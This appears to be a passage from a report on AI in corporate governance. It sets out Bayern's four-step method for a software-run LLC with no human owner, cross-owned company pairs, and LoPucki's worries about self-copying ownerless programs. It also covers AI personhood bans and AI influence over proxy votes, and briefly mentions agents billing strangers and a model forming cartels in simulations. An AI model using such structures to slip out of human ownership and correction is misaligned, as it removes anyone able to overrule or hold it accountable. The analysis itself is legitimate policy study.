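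Board minutes may not show how much the directors deliberated. Bell notes that minutes should include the key points of discussion and the broad reasons for a decision, but need not record what each director contributed. Minutes stating that the board "considered the proposal and approved it" could describe a meeting with an hour of argument or one with no discussion. Bell also warns against recording every word, because directors who fear that a transcript will end up in court may speak less frankly.

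A defender of the present rules can reply that the threat of liability makes directors careful long before anyone sues. This is partly true, since a lawsuit takes years and can damage a director's reputation even if it fails. Regulators can also bring cases when shareholders do not. In the Australian regulator's case against directors and officers of the casino company Star, Judge Michael Lee advised boards to adopt formal policies on AI instead of tolerating informal use.

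But the threat is weak in the situation that matters most here, where honest directors rely too heavily on an AI. Any damages from Hale's lawsuit would go to Toland Pumps, so even if he recovered the full $2 million, his 5 percent stake would gain only $100,000 in value. A charter clause could eliminate damages for carelessness, and to win an oversight claim he would have to prove bad faith. Shareholders have gotten past the first stage with such claims, in cases about food safety at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell and aircraft safety at Boeing. But those boards were accused of failing to monitor deadly risks, and a board that reads its AI's reports and always agrees with them looks much more diligent.

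Fear of liability can also lead directors to protect themselves without regaining control. The siblings could ask a second AI to review the first one's proposal for the foundry and keep both reports on file. The second report might catch a mistake, and having both would probably help them in court, but they could still approve the purchase without knowing anything more about foundries.

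## Can a company operate with no human owner or manager?

American law may allow a company in which no human holds any position. A court could ask the Toland siblings why they approved a bad purchase, but it would have nobody to ask at such a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a limited liability company can lose its last owner and continue under the direction of software. Other scholars dispute his reading of the statutes, and he cites no court ruling on such a company.

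### How the last owner leaves

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, began with software that could already earn and spend money using Bitcoin, a digital currency that works without banks. He imagined a network of vending machines whose software hires people to install and restock them, a business similar to the one Claudius later ran at a loss. Software isn't a legal person but an LLC is, so Bayern looked for a way to put the software in charge of an LLC.

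Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique in four steps. Suppose Ruth Toland wants the online parts store to continue indefinitely without an owner:

1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever the store's software decides.
3. She transfers the computers and the rights to the software to the LLC.
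4. She withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The software is still not a legal person. The LLC owns the stock and makes the contracts, and the operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, as long as a court can verify what it decided. If a customer sues and nobody responds, the LLC could lose by default, so Ruth might have the LLC hire a lawyer in advance whose only authority is to defend it.

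The last step is the controversial one. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on a model statute, the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act. Under that act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is only a default rule, which an operating agreement can replace. The act lists the rules that an operating agreement may not change, and the 90-day rule is not on the list. Ruth could therefore write an agreement that removes it.

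In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. By 2019 he could cite an official comment on a later version of the act. It describes all the grounds for dissolution in that section as default rules, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. It is therefore hard to argue that the drafters forgot, although they may not have imagined anybody using the freedom as Ruth would.

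New York has a different rule. Bayern notes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that an LLC there may have no members for 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". A critic could object that a period has to end, while Ruth wants a permanent arrangement. She could set the period at 500 years, but a judge might be less willing to accept that than an extra month for a family settling an estate.

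Even if the 90-day rule applied and the store's LLC dissolved, it would remain a legal person while it collected what it was owed, paid its debts and sold its assets. This winding-up sometimes takes years, and Bayern argues that software could direct it too.

### Two companies that own each other

Ruth can avoid the argument about missing members by forming two LLCs. One runs the parts store and the other owns the warehouse. She gives both the same kind of operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each LLC's only member is now the other LLC, which is a legal person but not a human being.

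Delaware prevents a similar arrangement from working in corporations. A subsidiary can't vote the shares it holds in its parent, because managers could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in power. Bayern says LLC statutes typically contain no such ban. The two LLCs wouldn't need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements already commit them to follow the software.

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's reading of the zero-member rules questionable, but considers the cross-owned pair probably lawful in all or nearly all states. His agreement carries weight because he wants nobody to try it and would have preferred to find that the law forbids it. Two LLCs that own each other are therefore a safer choice than one with no members for anyone who wants a software-run company today.

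LoPucki thinks corporations could do the same. Delaware requires directors to be human, but it lets a corporation's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, assign management to someone other than a board. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation with a clause stating that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter. On LoPucki's reading, two corporations without boards could manage each other, with a single program directing both. But the charter shows only that the filing office accepted the document, and a court might disagree if creditors or shareholders challenged it.

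Ruth could also keep human members and leave them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen mostly at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision needs 990 votes, and 20 members have promised in advance to vote no, so the members can never overrule the software. Four friends who support the project could get a similar result by requiring their own unanimous consent and signing contracts not to interfere.

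These members would have a formal role but no practical control. A single member with ordinary powers would threaten the arrangement more, since that person could rewrite the operating agreement and take the profits.

### Would a court honour the arrangement?

Bayern's main opponent on the legal question is Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. By Bayern's account, Scherer relies partly on definitions. New York law defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so he argues that an LLC without members stops being an LLC. He also argues that statutes based on the uniform act require either members or managers to run the company. New York's law refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that legislators expected humans to have ultimate control.

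Bayern has good answers to the narrower points. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same law specifically covers LLCs that have lost their last member. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so Ruth's store would count as member-managed even with no members. The objection about pronouns is answered by the fact that companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

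Bayern also disputes the claim that legislators never contemplated a company without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default time limit for finding one. Lawyers use these "shelf" companies to have an LLC ready for a future client. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company differs from one that software runs. The example shows that an LLC can legally exist without members, but it gives a court little evidence of whether legislators meant to allow one that trades for decades and never acquires an owner.

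Scherer objects more broadly that courts would find the result absurd, even if the statute's wording permits it. Bayern replies that judges would face a particular dispute, probably long after the company had started doing business. In his example, an LLC directed by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC and sue. He asks what harm the neighbours have suffered, and whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money.

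This is a good reason not to cancel the sale, but a court could leave past sales alone and still order the company to be wound up. It is harder to say who would receive the money left after the company had paid its debts, since it has no members to claim it. Fagan has considered how property law might reassign the assets of AI systems with untraceable owners.

It is also unclear who would bring the case. A satisfied customer would have no reason to sue, and nobody outside the company normally sees its operating agreement. Bayern adds that the people behind the company could rewrite the agreement or lie about it if someone asked, or could name a false member from the start. His point is that the practice would be hard to detect, which would be equally true if the law clearly prohibited ownerless companies.

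A creditor or state official could have a reason to sue and the means to obtain the documents. Until one of them sues, both sides are predicting how judges would read laws written for other purposes. As recently as September 2026, AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* said only that it "might be possible" to set up a corporation run by AI agents that are not legal persons, and described this as a future source of evidence.

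If one state's courts accept the arrangement, other states will probably have to recognize it. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, wherever it does business. Ruth could therefore form her LLC in a permissive state and sell pump parts in all fifty states.

### What could go wrong

Bayern sees few systematic drawbacks in letting software run a company without members. Anyone with an LLC can already let an AI make all the company's decisions, so removing the human seems to change little. LoPucki thinks even a human who never interferes matters, and gives three reasons.

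Most people, however greedy, stop at some point, but software may not. The authorities can also threaten a human controller with prison, and friends or relatives can shame them. Unlike a person, an algorithm can be copied and running in another company within hours.

LoPucki illustrates the last danger with ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning software-run companies. If a program places a copy of itself in each, an average of one copy will survive. If the ten decisions are independent, the chance that at least one survives is about 65 percent. A human owner could also form ten companies, but a court could order the owner's arrest or treat the companies as a single business.

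His strongest point is about deterrence. Bottleneck Labs could stop its agents from billing strangers because people there were watching and could intervene. If the agents had been running an LLC with no members, the strangers could still have complained to the payment company or sued, but there would have been no owner to call. His point about ruthlessness depends more on the particular system. Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in simulations, while Claudius gave its inventory away, and an ownerless company run by a generous program would probably just go bankrupt.

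A founder also needs a reason to give away a working business. Bayern suggests that some would enjoy the technical challenge and that others might want a service that covers its costs without making a profit. LoPucki adds philanthropists who don't trust charities to follow their instructions, terrorists, and people hoping to escape liability. The founder could keep the income by instructing the software to send her any surplus. But the Toland siblings could get the same income by remaining members, and they would keep the right to replace the software. Honest owners of profitable firms therefore have little to gain from giving them up, which supports LoPucki's prediction that these companies would prosper first in crime.

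Bayern and LoPucki disagree about whether leaving the company would protect its founder. Bayern thinks a designer who carelessly released a dangerous system would probably still be liable for that carelessness. LoPucki expects prosecutors to have trouble proving that a founder who set only a general goal, such as making money, intended the crime that followed.

### Forms that still need a person

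Other legal forms can operate without owners or be run by software, but most still include someone who can be held responsible. Several states have changed their business laws to accommodate companies that run on code (Reyes 2021). Vermont, for example, lets an LLC govern itself "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology, in which many computers keep a shared record that no single party controls.

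Wyoming lets an LLC register as a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO's rules run as blockchain software, and its members typically vote using digital tokens. Software can help manage the company, but a DAO usually still has members who can vote to change the code. Such laws make it more normal for software to govern a company, but they don't settle whether every member can leave. Wyoming also requires a registered agent in the state to receive legal papers. The agent can be a company and has no say in the business.

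A nonprofit corporation or foundation can exist without owners. LoPucki gives the example of California, where a nonprofit may have no members and its directors choose their own successors. The directors hold the authority in such an organization, so an AI could gain real authority by advising them but could not simply take their place.

A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim, such as maintaining a garden, instead of for named beneficiaries. It needs a trustee to hold the title and carry out that aim, and usually someone with the power to enforce it. The trustee may be a trust company, but it still has duties and can be sued. Someone who wanted software to spend their fortune after their death could tell the trustee to follow its recommendations, though a trustee who did so blindly might be in legal trouble.

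Outside the United States, the rules can be stricter. A British company needs at least one human director. LoPucki notes that shareholders of a German limited liability company who intentionally or through gross negligence let a person ineligible to be a director manage it are liable to the company for the resulting damage. The German rule refers to a person, so a court would have to decide whether it also covers software. Arbel (2026) proposes a corporate form called the A-corp, which AI systems would run but humans would own.

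### Which states have banned AI personhood?

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood. AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Idaho passed the first law in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and its supporters were mainly concerned about legal rights for animals and the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

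Utah's law shows these mixed origins. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it in AI, and applies the same ban to plants, weather, bodies of water and astronomical objects. In January 2025 the Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, challenged the ban in court, arguing that it unconstitutionally takes away judges' power to develop the law.

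According to FastDemocracy, a site that tracks legislation, Tennessee's law was enacted in April 2026 and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the legal meaning of "person". Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives companies' appointment of robots as chief executives as one reason for the bill. But the new definition would prevent such an appointment only where another rule requires the officer to be a person.

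Bills in Ohio and Missouri directly address the appointment of AI systems to company roles. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar an AI from serving as an officer, director, manager or in a "similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any attempt to appoint one. A company could not give an AI the kind of title that Samruk-Kazyna gave SKAI. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning property and make an AI's owner or user responsible for harm it causes.

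The Ohio bill has not become law. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. The Alliance for Secure AI testified for the bill, and TechNet, which represents technology companies, testified against it.

Missouri's main bill, the General Assembly's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, contains almost the same ban on appointments and got further, but failed. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HCS HBs 1746 & 1769* summary records a 10–0 committee vote in its favour, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) shows another recommendation, by 9 votes to 0, on 30 March 2026. Ungovr, which tracks AI legislation, lists the bill as having died when the legislature adjourned.

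A Missouri Senate bill, the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, combined a ban on AI managers with a rule on parent companies. If an AI caused significant harm, a court could have made a parent company pay when it had deliberately left a subsidiary too poor to cover the damages. The House version had nearly the same rule on AI managers but left out the one on parent companies. It would also have protected an AI's developers and deployers from punitive damages for negligence if they had followed recognised standards for managing AI risk.

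### Why a software-run company may escape the bans

Suppose Ruth's ownerless parts store operates in Utah. Utah courts are barred from recognising the store's software as a legal person, but the store doesn't need them to, because the LLC owns the stock and signs the contracts. Companies are not on Utah's list of things that cannot be persons. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, explicitly counts a corporation or company as a person. AI Frontiers also says that the exclusion laws do not address whether non-persons can run a corporation.

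Utah's definition of legal personhood leaves some room for argument. It includes the rights of "a person other than an individual" (Utah Legislature, 2024), which would cover a company's rights. An opponent could say that enforcing Ruth's operating agreement effectively gives those rights to the software. Ruth's lawyer would answer that the rights belong to the LLC, as they would if it had human members. The wording favours Ruth, since a different reading would cast doubt on any company that lets software make binding decisions.

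The Ohio bill would give Ruth more trouble. It covers AI that serves in a role similar to a manager's, even if no one appointed it, and her software arguably does. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a summary by the legislature's research staff, Strohacker (2025) also reads the bill as denying AI any recognised status as a controller of property. A court could use either provision to stop Ruth's store, but it would then need to explain why an ordinary retailer may let software reorder stock, since that software also decides how to spend a company's money.

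Another part of the bill would assign assets that an AI manages to the "person" responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, and the bill counts companies as persons. If the LLC operates its own software, the LLC could itself be the responsible person and own the assets. Missouri's bills have the same gap, because they assign the assets to responsible individuals "or legally recognized organizations".

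Ruth could also form the LLC outside Ohio. The law of the state where it was formed would normally govern its internal affairs, so Ohio might have difficulty declaring its management void. Ohio could still make the company pay for harm to people there.

A more ordinary company could avoid the ban even more easily. Ruth could keep the title of manager and spend a minute each week approving the software's decisions. No AI would hold a position, but the software would have as much real authority as before.

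### Are the bans a good idea?

Supporters of the bills want humans to be held responsible for what AI does. According to the Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), the Ohio bill's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, aims to rule out the defence that the AI did it. In the Missouri House of Representatives' *Witness Appearance Form* (2026), an attorney who testified for the Missouri bill wanted liability to fall on whoever develops and deploys the system. If AI systems were legal persons, a company might try to avoid liability by blaming a system that has no money.

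AI Frontiers opposes the bans as premature but concedes other risks. An AI with legal rights might accumulate wealth or political power in ways that harm people. Because AI systems are easy to copy, one company could create an enormous number of new legal persons, which would be especially dangerous if they could vote.

On the other side, AI Frontiers argues that personhood could one day help the law control AI. An advanced agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them might give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. Personhood might also help when a victim can't show that any particular human was at fault. A broad ban on AI personhood would prevent judges from trying even a limited status designed to impose liability. AI Frontiers admits that researchers don't yet know whether such incentives would work.

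If Bayern is right about LLCs, the argument for AI personhood is weaker, because a software-run LLC already has property that a court can seize, and a victim can sue it under its own name. A state could learn whether the threat of losing assets changes an AI's behaviour without giving the AI any new status. The case for the bans on AI personhood would also be weaker, because refusing to treat software as a person does not stop it from using a company, which is a legal person.

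The bans on AI personhood have little immediate effect, since American law already does not treat AI as a person. Rules that hold owners responsible, like those in the Ohio bill, would do more for accountability, and a legislature could pass them without declaring anything about personhood or consciousness. They would still be of limited use against a company whose only owner is another company run by the same software.

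To prevent that, a state would have to change its company law. It could forbid operating agreements from removing the 90-day rule and require at least one human at the end of every chain of ownership. Bayern's 1,000 powerless members would satisfy both requirements, so the state would also need to ensure that some of those humans could overrule the software. LoPucki doubts that states would go so far, because they compete to sell company charters and the buyers prefer fewer rules. In 2004, fees and taxes from this business supplied 27 percent of Delaware's budget.

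## How could AI come to control investment funds and shareholder votes?

As long as Ruth Toland's parts store has an owner, someone can overrule its software. An investment fund can have thousands of owners, but hardly any of them try to direct it. They already leave a fund manager to choose the shares and cast the votes. An AI that took over the manager's work would therefore gain influence over many companies at once, without any change in who owns them.

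### From a saver to a company

Elena, an invented nurse, pays $300 a month into a pension fund. The fund's trustees hire an asset manager, who buys shares in Toland Pumps, which the siblings have since listed on a stock exchange. The pension fund legally owns the shares on behalf of Elena and its other members, but the manager decides when to sell them and usually how to vote them.

An AI could help the trustees choose a manager, or it could do the manager's job of picking shares and casting votes. It could also decide whether to lend the shares to another investor for a fee. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) state that a lender normally cannot vote shares that are on loan, because title passes to the borrower. The firm expects that most votes will matter too little to clients to justify giving up the fee. Software that manages the lending could therefore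 give away the vote on Elena's shares without taking into account what the vote is about.

Some firms already have power over votes without owning shares. Proxy advisers sell research on company meetings and recommend how to vote. The two largest, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, together hold more than 90 percent of the market, according to a December 2025 executive order quoted in ESG Today's *JPMorgan Replaces Proxy Advisors with New Internal AI Platform*. Brian Daly, who heads the division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that oversees fund managers, complained in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026) that proxy advisers had learned to influence companies without buying a single share. He was arguing for weakening the advisers, but his description is accurate, and it would also apply to an AI that recommends votes.

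### Choosing the investments

A fixed trading algorithm applies a view that a person already holds. A manager might program it to buy shares in the hundred companies in an index that are cheapest relative to their profits, and to update the list every month. The manager can then explain exactly why it bought shares in a particular company, such as Toland Pumps.

An agent built on a language model could instead read Toland's annual report, notice that dealers are taking longer to pay, conclude that sales will fall, and sell the shares. The manager may have given it only a goal and a limit on risk. Even if both systems trade the same amount of money, the agent has more real authority, because it acted on a view of Toland that nobody at the firm had held before.

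Hedge funds have moved part of the way from fixed rules towards AI agents. In 2024 Bridgewater opened a fund of about $2 billion in which machine learning makes most of the investment decisions. In 2025 Man Group described a system that proposes trading signals, writes the code for them and tests them on past data, while people decide which signals to use with real money. They approve strategies, not individual trades, so one committee decision can lead to thousands of purchases that no one reviews separately.

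Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund in Abu Dhabi, has brought AI into its investment committee. Investment committees usually consider fewer and larger deals than trading funds do, so their members have time to challenge an AI's analysis, much as Samruk-Kazyna's directors can challenge SKAI's. An AI would have more authority if it also chose which deals reached the committee, because members couldn't overrule its rejection of a deal they never saw.

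The system that picks a fund's shares may ignore how the companies are run. Daly's speech, reproduced in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, describes managers whose models search only for patterns that predict returns. Many of these managers consider votes on directors irrelevant to their strategy. They often vote anyway, using a proxy adviser's default settings, because voting seems safer than not voting. Such a manager has votes only because it trades shares, and it has little reason to examine how another system uses them.

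### Agents that trade for retail customers

Ordinary investors can now delegate trading without hiring a manager. In May 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced that customers would soon be able to direct AI agents to trade shares for them. The agent works in a separate account and can use only the money the customer deposits there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). A customer could ask it to build a portfolio from scratch or adjust one as opportunities arise.

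If Ruth deposits $5,000 of her savings, the agent can't access the rest, which limits how much a bad agent can lose. But she might check its choices as rarely as Elena checks her pension. If she does check, Ruth can read every trade and withdraw all her money the same day, while Elena would have to persuade the trustees.

The sums in any one account may be small, but many customers could use the same agent. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Foster and Sherman (2026), asked the SEC for its views on trading by such agents. They accepted that agents might help people invest faster and with better information, but raised concerns about investor protection, brokers' duties and market integrity.

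### What people still decide at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which oversees more than $4.3 trillion, has gone further than most in using AI for shareholder votes. In January 2026 it was reported to be replacing proxy advisers with an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, for votes at American companies. The tool collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to an internal memo seen by ESG Today. It also recommends votes to portfolio managers, who choose the investments, according to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026).

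JPMorgan's own documents don't support the claim in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (Torrenzano, 2026) that the firm would "rely solely" on Proxy IQ. Under its voting guidelines, committees of senior officers approve the firm's policies every year. Some of these policies fix the vote in advance for every company, unless an employee argues for an exception. An employee called a proxy administrator reviews that argument and can refer it to one of the committees.

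Votes on executive pay, mergers and contested board elections have no fixed answer. The proxy administrator decides whether to bring such a vote to the portfolio managers or rely on the firm's experience with similar votes. Portfolio managers may also vote their own clients' shares differently from their colleagues. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) counts 2,198 proposals with split votes in 2025, about 2 percent of the 100,672 the firm voted on.

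JPMorgan's staff faced a difficult vote in 2025, in a fight over the board of the energy company Phillips 66. An activist investor wanted four seats, the sale or separation of two businesses and, later, a new chief executive. The staff met both sides and studied their filings. They agreed that the refineries had done badly but doubted the case for breaking up the company, so they backed two of the activist's four candidates, who had experience they thought the board lacked. Software could have summarised the filings, but the staff also had to judge which parts of the activist's argument were right.

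Most votes get far less attention than this. JPMorgan's stewardship team, the specialists who handle voting and talk to companies about governance, had 31 members at the end of 2025. Split evenly among them, the year's proposals would have come to more than 3,200 each, or about 13 every working day. The fixed policies settle many of these, and portfolio managers share the work, but the volume still makes a short AI summary attractive. It also means an error in that summary might go unnoticed.

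The firm has removed some outside sources that could have exposed such an error. Its staff stopped seeing proxy advisers' recommendations in 2025, and since April 2026 it has used no proxy adviser's research on American companies, except where it has a conflict of interest or must delegate the vote. Portfolio managers can still read a company's filings or call its directors. But a manager who relies on the internal summary, like Daniel Toland when he asked for one recommended credit limit, has no other recommendation to compare it with.

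JPMorgan still delegates some votes. An outside voting service has full authority to decide votes for its Tax-Smart Index strategies, and such a service may also vote shares that the firm holds only in certain index funds. If that service used an AI, JPMorgan's portfolio managers would not make the final decision on those votes.

It would help to know how often portfolio managers reject Proxy IQ's recommendations, and whether the rejected ones turn out to be mistakes. JPMorgan voted against company management in about 10.5 percent of its votes in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how often its portfolio managers overrode its own software.

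### The 2026 voting season

The other early example is Wells Fargo's wealth-management business, which stopped using ISS in January 2026. *Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026) describes the business's new system as an AI-enabled voting tool, but the bank's announcement (Wells Fargo, 2026) emphasizes its own voting policy and instructions, which the financial-technology company Broadridge helps to administer. The change covers client accounts where the bank has authority to vote. It doesn't cover the Wells Fargo mutual funds, whose shares a separate company votes (Romanek, *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors*).

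Carter and colleagues, who advise companies at the consulting firm Teneo, looked for signs that ISS was losing influence. For each kind of proposal at S&P 500 annual meetings in the first half of 2026, they compared the average vote when ISS agreed with management and when it did not. Executive pay plans that ISS opposed got 28 percentage points less support than those it backed, up from 26 points in 2025. The gap also grew for social proposals from shareholders, from 18 points to 24. It shrank from 35 points to 23 for governance proposals, and slightly for director elections.

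Carter and colleagues conclude that ISS's influence has not waned, but their figures can't distinguish shareholders who followed ISS's advice from those who already agreed with it. ISS opposed fewer pay plans than the year before. If it stopped opposing borderline plans, the ones it still opposed would have been unpopular even without its advice.

The figures also provide little evidence about Proxy IQ's effect. JPMorgan's staff had already stopped seeing ISS's recommendations by the 2025 season, so comparing 2025 with 2026 would miss that change. One manager's votes would also barely move an average across 500 companies. Average support for shareholder proposals was 27.9 percent, the highest in recent years, according to Broadridge data reported in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026). But fewer proposals reached a vote, so support may have risen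 only because the weaker ones had disappeared. The season's results are therefore consistent with AI having changed many of JPMorgan's votes or almost none.

### Three managers and one model

An AI could have much more influence if several fund managers used it. Suppose three managers together hold 20 percent of Toland Pumps and vote as the same model recommends. Shareholders propose selling the foundry, and the holders of 75 percent of the shares vote. The proposal needs more than half of the votes cast, which is more than 37.5 percent of all shares. If the model favours the sale, the three managers contribute 20 percent. The other voters hold 55 percent and must contribute just over 17.5 percent, so the sale passes if about 32 percent of their shares are voted for it.

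In general, if a fraction T of all shares votes and a fraction b votes together in favour, the support needed from the other voters is

(T/2 − b) / (T − b).

If 75 percent of a company's shares are voted, including 20 percent controlled by the model, a sale the model supports needs about 32 percent of the other votes to pass. If the model opposes the sale, the other voters must supply all 37.5 percentage points needed for a majority, which is 68 percent of their votes.

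A merger is harder to pass because Delaware law ordinarily requires a majority of all shares, including those that nobody votes. The same three managers would therefore have the most influence when they opposed a merger.

| | Needed from the other voters if the model is in favour | Needed if the model is against |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposal, majority of votes cast | 32% | 68% |
| Merger, majority of all shares | 55% | 91% |

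The turnout in this example is realistic. *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026) reports that when Goldman Sachs shareholders voted in 2025 on $80 million in retention bonuses for two executives, holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote, and roughly a third of the votes cast were against. Holders of about 50 percent of all shares therefore voted for the bonuses, and holders of about 25 percent voted against. If supporters with 20 percent of all shares had instead followed a model that recommended voting against, the bonuses would have lost by roughly 45 percent to 30 percent.

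People who now ignore their ballots could dilute such a bloc by voting. But Torrenzano reports that in September 2025 the SEC approved a programme at ExxonMobil that lets individual shareholders automatically vote as the board recommends. More votes of this kind would help a bloc that sides with the board and make it harder for an opposing bloc to win.

Fund managers who follow the same AI model will make the same mistakes. Suppose three managers would each vote against their clients' interests on 10% of proposals. If they use separate methods and their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on the same proposal about once in 1,000 proposals. If they follow one model, all three will be wrong on 100 of those 1,000. Each manager makes the same number of mistakes in both cases, so a client who looked only at its own manager's record would notice no difference.

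### Who is the adviser?

American law treats the AI's choices in these examples as those of a person or company. The Investment Advisers Act defines an investment adviser as a person or company in the business of advising others about securities for pay. Large advisers generally register with the SEC and smaller ones with a state, although there are exemptions. An AI that runs a fund can't register, so the firm that offers the fund has to, and that firm owes its clients a fiduciary duty however much it delegates to software.

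This works well when a fund manager buys and uses an AI. Elena's trustees know whom they hired, and the manager can't escape its duty by blaming a model. It works less well for a retail customer's agent. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) asks whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades is giving investment advice. If it is, the adviser might be the company that developed the agent, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to customers.

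Suppose Ruth connects a general-purpose agent to her brokerage account and tells it to invest in water technology. The developer could deny giving investment advice on the grounds that its program also writes letters and plans holidays. The broker could say that it only carries out orders, and both could add that Ruth wrote the instructions. A platform that advertised its own stock-picking agent and charged for it would find it much harder to deny giving advice. LexBlog expects that the SEC may settle such questions case by case through enforcement, with lawsuits that could last for years.

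As with company directors, the law holds a person responsible because remedies such as a fine or an industry ban would achieve little against a program.

### Whose voting power must be disclosed?

A second set of rules is meant to inform the market about who might be gaining control of a listed company. Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act and related rules, anyone who becomes the beneficial owner of more than 5 percent of a class of the company's voting shares must disclose it. A beneficial owner is anyone who has or shares the power to vote or sell the shares, or to direct someone else to do so. This definition separates control from legal ownership, much as Gardiner Means did, so an asset manager can be the beneficial owner of shares that legally belong to its clients.

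The rule again requires a person, so an AI with complete discretion over a fund would not appear in the filing, and the manager would report the shares. The company that supplies the AI might count as a beneficial owner if the manager had signed over the power to direct votes. It probably would not if the manager could reject the AI's recommendations, even if the manager never did. Because the rule depends on the legal power to vote, it can miss cases where the recommendations decide the vote in practice.

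Suppose ten managers each hold 2 percent of Toland Pumps and follow the same model. None of them crosses the threshold, so no disclosure under this rule would show that one model guides 20 percent of the votes. If the law treated the ten as a group, they would have to disclose their combined holdings. But a group generally requires some agreement to act together in buying, holding, voting or selling shares, and firms that separately bought the same popular product have not obviously made one.

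The SEC may have to decide a similar question about proxy advisers. The December executive order directs its chairman to consider whether managers who use the same proxy adviser can form a group. In his January speech, Daly mentioned a "real concern" that habitually following one adviser could make managers a group. According to a law-firm commentary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *SEC Investment Management Director Questions ‘Vote-All’ Proxy Practices*, the industry would probably challenge such a rule. If the SEC adopted one anyway, it would be hard to explain why ten managers who habitually follow the same AI should be exempt.

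### What the American regulator wants

The SEC has so far done more to encourage advisers' use of AI than to restrict it. In June 2025 it withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to address conflicts of interest in their use of predictive technology. Chairman Atkins presents the agency's treatment of electronic trading in the 1990s as a model, because it gave new systems room to develop (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*).

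Daly invited advisers to imagine an AI agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting documents, compares them with the adviser's values and recommends votes almost for free. He added that people must review the output and that AI should enhance human judgement without replacing it. He was speaking for himself, and his remarks are not binding. Dechert's *SEC's Daly Renews Call for Engagement on Advisers Voting Proxies* (2026) reports that in July he repeated his invitation to rethink voting practices.

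In the same speech, Daly gave a good reason for caution about his own suggestion. He observed that managers can override a proxy adviser's default votes, but that overriding any default takes effort. He also asked whether clients benefit from a manager's expertise if the manager's record on important votes nearly matches a proxy adviser's standard policy. Both points apply equally to a manager who accepts whatever an AI recommends, and a cheap AI makes it easier to vote on matters the manager has never thought about.

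His other suggestion is that some index funds, which hold every company in an index, could reasonably decide not to vote if their clients know about it. This would reduce AI's influence over companies because an AI can't cast votes that a fund leaves unused. However, the remaining voters would gain power, including any bloc that follows a shared model.

SEC examiners have begun asking how investment advisers train employees to use AI and how they supervise that use, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026). These questions could uncover a firm where nobody reads the AI's work, but examining firms one at a time is less likely to reveal that many careful firms depend on the same model.

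### Can clients and competitors correct the AI?

Clients can leave, which is the best reason not to worry. Elena's trustees can dismiss a manager whose AI invests badly, and other managers would compete for the business. Some clients can also take back their votes. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) describes a choice of voting policies for eligible clients. Torrenzano reports that only 8 percent of BlackRock's funds offered such a choice and that many individuals never vote, so voting choice is still a limited check for most savers.

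Clients also have to notice that something is wrong before they decide to leave, which is difficult even when the problem is poor returns. Suppose an AI-run fund would trail the market by 2 percentage points a year on average, but the yearly gap typically varies by 6 points around that average. Clients would need about 36 years of results before the average shortfall was twice the statistical uncertainty, a common standard for ruling out luck. Confirming that a fund beat the market by the same amount would take just as long. Fraud or a sudden collapse would be obvious much sooner.

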